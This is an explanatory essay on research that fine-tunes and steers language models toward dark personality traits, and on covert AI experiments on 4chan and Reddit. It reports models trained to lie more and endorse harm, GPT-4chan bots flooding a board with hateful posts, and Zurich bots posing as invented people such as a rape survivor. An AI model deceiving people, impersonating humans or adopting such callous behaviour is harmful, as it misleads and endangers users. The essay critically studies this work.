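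Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. A con artist needs cognitive empathy, but affective empathy would hinder the con. People with strong dark traits tend to have weak affective empathy but fairly normal cognitive empathy. One empathy questionnaire, the ACME, divides affective empathy into resonance, which is concern for others, and dissonance, which includes pleasure at their pain.

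### Dark traits in 318 people

Lulla and colleagues first gave 318 human volunteers questionnaires on dark personality traits (the SD3) and empathy (the ACME), several games of risk, a set of moral dilemmas and a message game. In the message game, a sender who knows what two options pay each player tells a receiver, who doesn't know, which one to prefer. In three of the six rounds, a lie earns the sender more at the receiver's expense. In the other three, telling the truth helps the receiver and costs the sender little or nothing.

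The dilemmas came in pairs. One pair concerned painful experiments on animals, either to find a cure for AIDS or to test cosmetics. A rule against causing harm conflicts with a calculation of the consequences in the AIDS version, while both count against the experiments in the cosmetics version.

The researchers then looked for the measures that best predicted each trait in the 277 people with complete data. Pleasure at others' pain was the strongest predictor of the overall dark score. Machiavellian people were more willing to cause harm for a greater good. Narcissists reported more cognitive empathy and told more lies.

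The finding about narcissists and lies is weak. When the researchers tested their narcissism formula on people they had left out of the calculation, it did worse than guessing the average score for everyone (R² = −0.09, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the average). The psychopathy formula did much better (R² = 0.54), but it used only the two affective empathy scores, age and sex, so its result mainly shows that people answer one questionnaire consistently with another.

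### Fifty-six fine-tuned models

In the second half of the study, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned eight versions of each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. For four of the versions, they took statements from older questionnaires and paired each with the most antisocial answer, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". One version was trained on 36 statements for Machiavellianism, one on 40 for narcissism, one on 64 for psychopathy, and one on all three sets combined. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy statements, so its models were trained without them. The other four versions, called "light", were trained on the opposite answers.

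The researchers tested every version five times. These are the average SD3 scores, with the change from the unaltered models in brackets:

| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
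| All three | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

The SD3 shares no statements with the training sets, so the models weren't repeating memorised answers. A tendency to give extreme answers doesn't explain the scores either. A model that picked 1 or 5 at random would average 3, which is above every score in the first row, but the dark models scored well above 3. The light models, trained on equally extreme answers, fell to 1.89.

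The results look more like one generally bad character than three distinct ones, though. All four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the training was meant to instil, partly because the models started highest there. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) found the same order in its own set of seven unaltered models, with psychopathy close to zero in most. But the increases weren't specific to the trained trait either. Machiavellian statements raised psychopathy more than the psychopathy statements did, although the 20 missing statements may have weakened the psychopathy training.

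The empathy results are the best evidence that the models extended the character beyond what they were trained on. A high dissonance score on the ACME means taking no pleasure in others' pain. Unaltered models scored 4.64 and the Machiavellian ones 2.39, the largest fall of any version, even though the Machiavellian training set hardly mentions feelings. Self-reported cognitive empathy rose from 3.62 to 4.16 in the narcissistic models, and narcissistic people also report more of it.

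On the moral dilemmas, models trained on all three sets endorsed harm that had no justification 44.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for unaltered models. For harm that served a greater good, the figure rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. The paired design makes it possible to estimate what changed. Let U be the probability that a respondent decides by the consequences, and D the probability that, if not, the respondent rejects the harm on principle. Then

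share rejecting unjustified harm = U + (1 − U)D

share rejecting justified harm = (1 − U)D

so U is the difference between the two shares. Applied to the published averages, this gives:

- for the unaltered models, U = 0.777 − 0.504 ≈ 0.27 and D ≈ 0.69;
- for the dark models, U = 0.557 − 0.281 ≈ 0.28 and D ≈ 0.39.

The dark models became callous, giving far less weight to avoiding harm but the same weight to consequences as before. Among the volunteers, Machiavellianism was associated mainly with harm that served a purpose, but in the models trained on that trait, pointless harm increased most, by 32 percentage points, compared with 22 for justified harm.

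Lying increased too. In the three rounds where lying was advantageous, unaltered models told 1.03 lies on average and the dark models 1.44. The narcissistic models told the most, 1.62, which Lulla and colleagues present as a match with human narcissists. But a model that answered at random would tell 1.5 lies, and the researchers acknowledge that their models followed instructions less well after training on such short answers. Random answering can't explain everything, since the models trained on all three sets still told the helpful truth in an average of 2.31 of three rounds. The narcissistic models told it in only 1.81, however, so both of their results are close to the 1.5 expected from random answers. The human finding they are supposed to match is also doubtful.

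The training sets contained no instructions to deceive or to endorse harm, as Lulla and colleagues stress, but the Machiavellian set taught models to disagree strongly that there is no excuse for lying and to agree strongly that one should tell people what they want to hear. The researchers also added a system prompt saying that the model's behaviour should reflect the traits, so a rise in lying is not surprising. It is more striking that 36 short answers were enough to change how a model responds to questions about empathy and harm, an effect related to emergent misalignment.

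### Steering a single model

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to try to produce the same traits without training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Another language model labels each feature based on the text that activates it.

To find the features, they had the model comment on 140 questionnaire statements, first as a ruthless manipulator and then as a kind and honest person. They picked the three features that differed most between the two sets of comments, which were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". Bare answers of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", the kind Lulla and colleagues had trained on, gave no usable signal.

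The main test was a set of 12 everyday situations, in which the model rated from 1 to 5 how it would act. With all three features turned up, its average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. It became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work (both from 2 to 4), and to retaliate for a public insult (from 2 to 3.4). On the ACME, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 while cognitive empathy fell slightly, from 3.92 to 3.50, which resembles the human pattern of understanding feelings without sharing them. But in the two situations classed as deception, the model was no more willing to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake or to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Its choices in the message game didn't change either.

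Telling the model in a short prompt that it was deeply Machiavellian had a far larger effect than steering, raising the average to 4.83 for the situations and 4.66 for the SD3. Stronger steering did not match this effect. When Berg and Lulla turned up five features instead of three, the model failed to give a valid answer in nine of the 12 situations.

Two of their other conclusions don't fit their own figures. They report, for example, that the three features reinforced one another, with a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate ones. Separately, the features raised the average for the situations by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, a total of 0.85, but together they raised it by only 0.77. A few situations did change only when all three were active.

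Berg and Lulla also tried features found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". They conclude that these features changed what the model said about itself but not how it behaved, because SD3 scores rose and the ratings of the situations did not. However, the same features raised the endorsement of unjustified harm from 20% to 46%, almost as much as the other features did (48%). Steering in the opposite direction, which should have made the model kinder, raised it to 40%. Because steering in either direction increased endorsement of harm, some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. The same could be true of the fine-tuned models.

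### Why the two studies disagree about deception

Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected honesty more thoroughly than kindness, and that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms inside the model. There are simpler possible explanations for why the fine-tuned models lied more and the steered one did not. The fine-tuning data included statements approving of lying, whereas none of the three steering features was specifically about deception. Lulla and colleagues also averaged over seven models, so a single model that did not lie more would not stand out.

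The message game was also a poor test of the steered model. The model made the same choices in every condition, even when prompted to be Machiavellian. Yet that prompt did affect its answers about deception in the 12 situations. If its two deception ratings had stayed at 1, its average across the situations could not have exceeded 4.33, but it was 4.83. Because the game didn't distinguish an ordinary assistant from one prompted to be manipulative, it can't show that steering left honesty intact. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still sent the same message, so its choice apparently didn't depend on who would gain. When asked to explain its choice, it answered that one outcome was better for it, even where its own payoffs were identical.

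The phrase "without deception" also depends on how Berg and Lulla sorted the situations, because the steered model did become more willing to deceive people in several of them. They classed letting a useful misunderstanding continue as exploitation, although a person can deceive by staying silent, and they classed taking credit for a team's work as grandiosity. Steering raised the model's willingness to let such a misunderstanding continue from 2 to 3.6. In the dilemmas, it also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. To find out whether steering and fine-tuning differ, researchers would have to apply both to one model and use a game in which its choices respond to the payoffs.

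### From questionnaire answers to character

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. They conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. For the 12 situations, Berg and Lulla report enormous effects, with a d of 10.62 for steering and 106.89 for the Machiavellian prompt.

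These figures are so high because the scores hardly varied between runs. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ. Berg and Lulla calculated it from five runs of one model and got 0.05 without steering and 0.09 with it. Dividing a rise of 0.77 by such small numbers gives a very large result. By the same method, the drop in cognitive empathy, which they describe as modest, would come to about 10.

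Running a model five times is more like having one person fill in a form five times than like surveying five people. Lulla and colleagues have a milder version of the same problem, because they count every run as a separate case and get more than 350 cases from seven base models. Contreras (2026) avoids it in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He put 300 questions to 25 models 30 times each and collected more than a quarter of a million answers, but treated them as a sample of 25 models.

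Contreras tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Because human traits might not suit machines, he wrote questions about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing borderline requests or adding disclaimers. The models' self-descriptions were very consistent, but they barely correlated with the ratings 151 people gave to samples of the models' writing (r = 0.09 on average). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation (r = 0.40), which could be chance with only 25 models.

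Questionnaires don't predict people's behaviour very well either. In humans, the correlation between a broad trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, according to Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They found that narrower questions work better for models, while questions about broad traits predicted nothing. When they asked 11 models how they intended to act in a specific task and then gave them the task in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 over three tasks, about the same as in people. When the task came in a separate conversation, the link disappeared for sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user's opinion. A model may therefore match its stated intentions only while they are still in the conversation.

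Giving a model a character doesn't close the gap between how it describes itself and how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves much more agreeable, but they didn't defer to users' opinions any more than before. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the self-descriptions of 25 models predicted their behavior poorly, even when the test situations came directly from the questionnaire statements.

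These studies didn't test models fine-tuned on antisocial answers, so they don't prove that the dark models were harmless. But a high SD3 score alone is not a reason to think that a model would cheat anyone. The dilemmas and the message game don't settle whether it would, because there too the model only picks a number or an option. Berg and Lulla even kept a system prompt telling the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire.

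The scores also depend on the stated purpose of the test. Popa and colleagues described about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait and counted how often seven models chose a dark response. When the scenario was a job interview at a psychological treatment centre, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. When it was an interview for a management job that involved making painful cuts, and the prompt told the models to appear ruthless, most models' scores for those two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points. Psychologists have long studied how people fake such tests, but people also have a character outside the test that friends and colleagues can describe. Researchers have to show that a language model has anything comparable.

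### Moral judgement in people and in imitations

The calculation with U and D has a weakness. It can't distinguish a respondent who no longer objects to harm from one who has simply become readier to say yes. Psychologists developed the CNI model to separate the two. It estimates three probabilities: C, that a person decides by the consequences; N, that, if not, the person follows the moral norm; and I, that, failing both, the person prefers to do nothing. The dilemmas vary in whether a norm forbids or demands the action, and in whether its benefits exceed its costs. If they do, the probability of acting is

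C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) when the norm forbids the action

C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) when the norm demands it

A person with C at 0.2 and both N and I at 0.5 acts 40% of the time when the norm forbids acting and 80% when the norm demands it. If N falls to 0, both figures become 60%, so what the norm requires no longer makes any difference.

In 2026, Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues used the CNI model of moral judgment to compare 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which the team had prompted to play characters with particular traits. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, from the newsletter Beautiful Minds, describes the results. Its author, a psychologist, helped create one of the study's scales, which measures kindly traits such as faith in humanity. People with stronger dark traits paid less attention to moral norms. The models'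 dark characters did too, but their sensitivity to norms was close to zero, a level the newsletter says no real person shows. The models also gave much the same answers for Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, although the prompts had explained the differences.

Wubuli and colleagues used prompts and Lulla and colleagues used fine-tuning, but in both cases the models did not keep the dark traits distinct. Yi and colleagues found something similar in fiction, where models portrayed schemers as openly aggressive. The models seem to capture that these characters are all bad, but not the different ways in which they are bad.

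Role-playing models can still get the broad direction of an effect right. *When AI "possesses" personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 370 people with GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0, which played characters with different levels of good and evil traits. In both the people and the models, good traits influenced moral judgements more than evil ones did. Wubuli and colleagues therefore think such models could be used to make a rough first guess at an effect's direction before anyone collects human data.

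### Learning from what people did

Centaur is a model trained on records of what people had done, whereas the studies of dark traits started from a description of a bad character. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues gathered 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices. They wrote each experiment out in plain text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, including the mistakes. Centaur models human error rather than vice. It reproduces mistakes such as repeating whatever choice was last rewarded when planning ahead would work better.

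The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models (these figures convert the published scores into typical probabilities). It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also captured differences between people, which most simulated societies lose. In one task, some people plan ahead, some rely on habit and some do both, and Centaur's simulated players included all three types. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes habit as the inferior strategy in that task. Centaur predicted an artificial agent's choices with only 35% accuracy, compared with 64% for people's choices.

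However, predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a player uses one slot machine for 55 rounds and then switches to another for 45. The rule "same as last time" gets 98 of the 99 later choices right, but if it plays by itself it never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found this sort of problem when they let Centaur play alone. In a task where the better machine changed halfway through, some of its simulated players never adapted. In another, people try out more options when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur scored and explored much as people do on that same task, so the result depends on which feature of the behaviour one measures. On a card-sorting test it had not trained on, Centaur made far more errors than people.

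*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that even perfect prediction would not explain anything, because Centaur models behaviour without any account of how people think. This is true of Centaur by itself, but a good predictor can still help someone build a theory. If Centaur can predict choices that the theory cannot, those choices follow some pattern that the theory leaves out.

### What psychology has gained

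Most of what these studies show about people comes from their human participants. Lulla and colleagues found links between dark traits, empathy and moral choices by testing 318 people, and they could have published that half of the study without altering any model. The same is true of the findings from the 404 people in the study by Wubuli and colleagues. *Associations of Aversive ('dark') Traits and Affiliative ('light') Traits with Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (2024) had already examined the same traits with the CNI model, using only human participants.

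Lulla and colleagues argue that the similarity between people and models points to a common pattern behind antisocial behaviour in any intelligence. A more ordinary explanation is that the models learned from human writing, in which manipulative people are usually callous too. A model that infers one trait from the other has learned how people describe bad characters. This association could interest psychologists who study stereotypes, but it isn't independent evidence about what makes people callous.

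The experiments have taught researchers more about models, including how little fine-tuning it takes to change their answers and how poorly they separate different vices. Researchers could have learned much of this at lower risk. Berg and Lulla's prompt produced a more extreme character than their steering did, and it left no altered model behind. Fine-tuning was necessary to learn what a small training set does to a model's weights, which prompts can't show, but not to learn how a language model portrays a narcissist.

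Psychologists could learn more about antisocial people from a model trained on people's choices, as Centaur was, than from one trained on the most extreme answer to every question. Lulla and colleagues already have the choices of 277 people in risk games, dilemmas and the message game. If a model trained on some of those people predicted the choices of the remaining high scorers better than a formula based on their questionnaires did, it would have captured something about dark traits that the questionnaires miss. The sample is probably too small for this, and few of those people will have extreme scores, so the next step would be to recruit more people rather than to make a darker model.

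## Experiments on people, with and without their knowledge

Questionnaires show little about how a model with a built-in vice affects the people who encounter it. In 2022, and again from late 2024, experimenters posted AI-written messages in online communities whose members thought they were talking to other people. The 2022 bots imitated the hatred of the board they posted on, while the later ones argued politely, in some cases under invented identities. Both times, the experimenters defended the deception partly by citing what they had learned from it. That defence depends on how much they learned and whether they could have learned the same from willing participants.

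### A hateful bot on a hateful board

4chan is a message board with anonymous users, and its "Politically Incorrect" section, /pol/, is notorious for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. In 2020, academics published three and a half years of /pol/ posts, about 134.5 million, for research. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model with six billion parameters, on these posts. In a video released on 3 June 2022, he called the result, GPT-4chan, "the most horrible model on the internet". He said it was good "in a terrible sense", because it had captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism and distrust of all information.

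By then Kilcher had already deployed the model on /pol/. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine bots made about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. He adjusted the bots and ran them again, bringing the total to about 30,000 posts.

Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that users started threads to work out who was behind the flood of posts, and suspected a government agent or a whole team. Some suggested a bot, but others objected that it didn't respond like one. Empty posts eventually revealed that it was a bot. Many people on /pol/ post pictures without text, and the model had learned to omit the text but couldn't add a picture. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

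The lingering suspicion is the most interesting observation from the episode, but it is only an anecdote. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) points out that users of /pol/ already regarded government infiltrators as a constant threat, so they may have been just as suspicious before the bots arrived. Kilcher could have tested this by keeping the bots out of a random half of the threads and comparing how people wrote in the two halves. He first planned a paper treating the episode as a sort of Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person, but he abandoned it. The posting therefore showed only that a small model could pass for human for a while on a board where most posts are short and strange claims are normal.

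### A more truthful model?

Kilcher also tested GPT-4chan on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs. The model scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3, and Kilcher said in his video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient (2022), gave a more mundane explanation for GPT-4chan's better score on the truthfulness test. On the multiple-choice part, all these models did worse than random guessing because they had absorbed popular myths from their training text. Suppose each question has four options and a model picks the myth so often that it gets only 20% right. If further training degrades its knowledge until it answers at random, its score rises to 25%, although it has learned nothing. GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers, but on that part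 an irrelevant answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false.

A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, supports Kurenkov's reading. It is a newer model, Qwen 2.5, trained on the same collection of posts. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5 after the training. A better model has more knowledge to lose, so the same damage that raised GPT-J's score could easily lower Qwen's.

Kilcher later argued that his result exposed a weakness in the test, and Vee accepts this as a legitimate contribution to research, which it probably is. He got the result by running the test on the model, and the 30,000 posts added nothing to it. Two of his sharpest critics, the graduate student Kathryn Cramer and the medical researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, did not object to anyone training such a model and testing it in private.

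### How the weights got out

Kilcher put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and published code for running it on a server, but withheld the code for the bots. In his notes on the model, he warned that it would probably produce hate speech and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. He had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the site did not yet have a way to restrict a model to approved users.

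Cramer, posting as KCramer, tried the model on four harmless tweets and reported the results in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on its Hugging Face page. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. From this she estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts had been toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, but they show that the model could produce toxic text from harmless prompts.

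In the same discussion, Oakden-Rayner proposed treating the model like sensitive medical data. Applicants would describe their research and sign an agreement, and might have to pass a course in research ethics first. Kilcher asked her to name one concrete harm from the model that nobody could have caused with GPT-J or a list of swear words.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but at first left the model up and switched off only the feature that let visitors try it on the page. He thought it could help researchers study both the limits of truthfulness tests and the parts of the web that already end up in other models' training text. After more complaints, his staff rushed out a system for restricting access, and soon blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one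 user had copied it to the Internet Archive.

Kilcher was asking about counterfactual uplift, the researchers' term for what a misuser can do with a release that they couldn't have done without it. Kurenkov answered in The Gradient that the release spared a programmer with no knowledge of AI the work of training a model. Kilcher replied that writing the bot was the hard part, since most sites require a login and even 4chan had blocked him. He also told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a particular target. His critics did not name an attack that used the model, so the uplift may well have been small.

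But Kilcher could have avoided even a small uplift with very little effort. He required researchers to write to him for the logs of his bots' conversations, and he could have required the same for the model. frzr-labs restrict their remake to researchers and safety teams whose credentials they can check, and forbid anyone to show its output to people who haven't agreed to see it.

### The open letter and Kilcher's defence

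On 21 June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement, "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which 360 people had signed by early July. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw no good reason to post tens of thousands of hateful messages as if a human had written them, on a board linked to white-supremacist violence.

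Kilcher had answered this charge two weeks earlier. He told Vice that he was a YouTuber and not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said that his bots' output was milder than most of what people post on /pol/, that nobody there was "even a bit hurt", and that his critics talked about harm without giving an example.

He was right that his critics had no example of harm, but he had measured nothing that could have provided one. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had reinforced the views of the board's users and might have pushed someone over the edge. No one could have told from the posts alone whether that had happened. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that foreseeable harm is a reason not to do something, and that nobody should have to wait for the damage. Keyes's argument is stronger because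 it doesn't depend on proving that someone was harmed.

### Invented people on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used the forum to measure how persuasive AI is, without telling anyone there.

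The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

1. It discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the models saw only the post. In the "personalised" condition, they also received the poster's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
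3. It generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. It posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that the timing looked human.

The draft doesn't mention that some of the replies included invented life stories. The forum's moderators found these when they read through the accounts. Their announcement to members, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), lists a man who described being raped at 15, a trauma counsellor, a black opponent of Black Lives Matter and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital. One comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths.

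The team told the moderators that it had checked every comment by hand to make sure none was harmful. The check makes the invented stories harder to excuse. A language model that writes "I'm a male survivor" may only be continuing a pattern, as Cicero was when it wrote that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. But a researcher is lying if they read that sentence, know it is false and post it so that a stranger will believe it.

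### What the deltas measured

These are the shares of comments that earned a delta:

| Condition | Share with a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The AI earned deltas at a much higher rate than the human commenters, and some obvious objections don't eliminate the gap. The team commented on 1,061 posts but left out of its analysis the 583 that later disappeared from the forum, which could have inflated the AI's rate. Even if none of the comments on those posts had earned a delta, the overall AI rate would still be about 6.6%, more than double the human rate. The team also checked that the AI's advantage didn't come just from answering quickly.

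The meaning of the gap is less clear, because the team randomly assigned posts among the three AI conditions but not between AI and human writers. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and often write in a hurry, whereas the AI's comment was the best of 16 attempts on a post that the system had judged suitable. The team also ranked the personalised condition above 98% of the forum's most successful commenters, but those commenters had chosen their own posts too. A delta is also a public courtesy on a forum where people ask for counterarguments, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a week later.

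The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret. If a poster is persuaded by someone who claims to have survived a rape, the claim may have mattered more than the argument. The team could have compared the comments that contained a false biography with those that did not, but the draft doesn't report that comparison, so it can't show how much of the effect came from good arguments and how much from false testimony.

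The random assignment does support one comparison, between personalised and generic replies, which differed by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way if the groups were of equal size. Profiling people's age, ethnicity and politics, the most intrusive part of the design, had no detectable benefit. Fine-tuning on successful human comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive, though this condition used only GPT-4o while the other two used three models.

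The researchers also reported that no user had voiced suspicion that an AI wrote the comments, and took this to suggest that AI botnets could blend into online communities. However, Reddit had removed some of the researchers' accounts for breaking its rules before the team disclosed the experiment, so the accounts blended in only partly.

### Approval, complaint and aftermath

The researchers told the moderators that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the committee had expressed reservations. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team applied in April 2024 for a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One of the project's four studies involved AI agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and asked for a better justification. It also advised the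 team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding, as Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. The researchers did not follow it, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments that appeal to people's values, and that the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

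In March 2025 the team disclosed the experiment to the moderators, admitted that it had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and apologised. It argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject's importance justified breaking the rule. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised that its committee would consult communities before such experiments in future. But it declined to oppose publication, saying that the study "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in late April.

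Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A researcher at Cornell University worried about the forum, which only works if its members trust that they are arguing with people. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. Zurich's data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that the profiling of users might have broken data protection law, though she had not opened a formal investigation at that point. The researchers then decided not to publish, the university told 404 Media.

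The moderators had made a serious argument that publication would reward the intrusion and encourage others to repeat it. But the decision not to publish came after the draft was already public, and Retraction Watch kept a copy online after the researchers withdrew theirs. The claim that AI is six times as persuasive as people therefore still circulates, without the peer review and shared data that might have shown how many of the deltas went to comments in which the AI posed as a rape survivor.

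### Persuasion experiments with volunteers

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with people who agreed to take part. One team tested 19 language models, some trained specifically to persuade, on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. With so many participants, researchers can detect effects far smaller than the 8-point margin of error in the Zurich comparison of personalised and generic replies. The Zurich results rest on 478 comments in a single forum.

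Experiments on volunteers can also help show whether it matters that people know an AI is arguing with them. In one that PsyPost describes, 955 people named a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, a finer measure than a delta. GPT-4o then argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. If that holds for other subjects, labelling the Zurich comments as AI-written might not have changed the result much, though members of a forum that bans undisclosed AI might react more strongly to the label than survey participants do.

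### What only the field can show

The Zurich team justified its secrecy by appealing to ecological validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the laboratory. Most persuasion experiments use paid participants who know that someone is observing them. People who agree to spend several minutes discussing politics with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and they don't face the usual distractions of reading online. A covert field experiment can reach people who came for their own reasons and aren't trying to please a researcher. It can also test whether a community notices the bots and how it changes if it does.

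Participants in the Zurich experiment didn't know they were being observed. But the setting was unusual, because people who post on r/changemyview have asked to hear opposing views, unlike someone who encounters a political bot under a news story. The experiment provided only partial evidence on detection, since users didn't complain but Reddit removed some accounts. It didn't measure the effect on the community, though the angry response to the disclosure suggests that this may have been the largest effect.

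GPT-4chan ran in an even more natural setting but produced less evidence, because Kilcher had no comparison group and measured only how much the bots posted and how people replied.

The moderators overstated their case when they claimed that none of this was necessary because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of their forum. The original poster can't respond to a new argument in a downloaded copy, so someone else has to judge whether it would have been convincing. Such a test is useful, but it measures how persuasive an argument looks rather than whether it changes the poster's mind.

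### When researchers may deceive people

Psychologists have deceived participants for decades. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association allows this only if the study has significant value and no workable method avoids deception, and it forbids deception that researchers expect to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception to participants as early as they can and let them withdraw their data. American rules for government-funded research also require that a study done without informed consent pose minimal risk, roughly no greater than the risks of everyday life. These rules did not bind a Swiss university, or Kilcher, who worked outside any institution and needed nobody's approval, as Vee notes, but they are a fair standard for judging both.

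Kilcher's experiment fails on necessity, because his one result that interested other researchers required no contact with 4chan. His defense on risk was stronger. He said that one more hateful voice hardly changes /pol/, in effect arguing that his bots added nothing to what its users meet every day. That is plausible for the regulars but less so for the teenagers who read the board, and the argument is weaker still because his bots were producing a tenth of the posts. As for debriefing, users could learn the truth from his video if they happened to see it. He could hardly have contacted them one by one on an anonymous board, which is a reason to choose another setting.

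In the Zurich case, the need for each deception has to be judged separately. The team had a reason to hide that an AI was writing, since people behave differently when they know. But it could have done this without making up a rape or profiling anyone, and the generic replies did about as well as the personalized ones. The fact that the study was impossible with disclosure doesn't justify the deception if part of the reason is that the community would have refused, as the moderators have said they would have. Cicero's opponents at least played on a site with a general notice about AI, whereas r/changemyview had a rule against undisclosed AI.

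The university judged the risk minimal, and it probably was for most of the posters, but not for anyone with a history of abuse who confided in an invented fellow survivor or took advice from an invented trauma counsellor. The debriefing was late and indirect. The team wrote to the moderators, who told the members about a month later. More than half of the posts the team commented on contributed nothing to its results, so it deceived those posters with no scientific benefit.

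It is less clear whether moderators can consent on behalf of millions of users. The r/changemyview team regularly helps researchers who ask first, and one of its moderators told Retraction Watch that observing members was acceptable but manipulating them was not. Other communities restrict observation too. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a forum for people with schizophrenia that objected when researchers used its posts, because its rules require moderators to approve all research.

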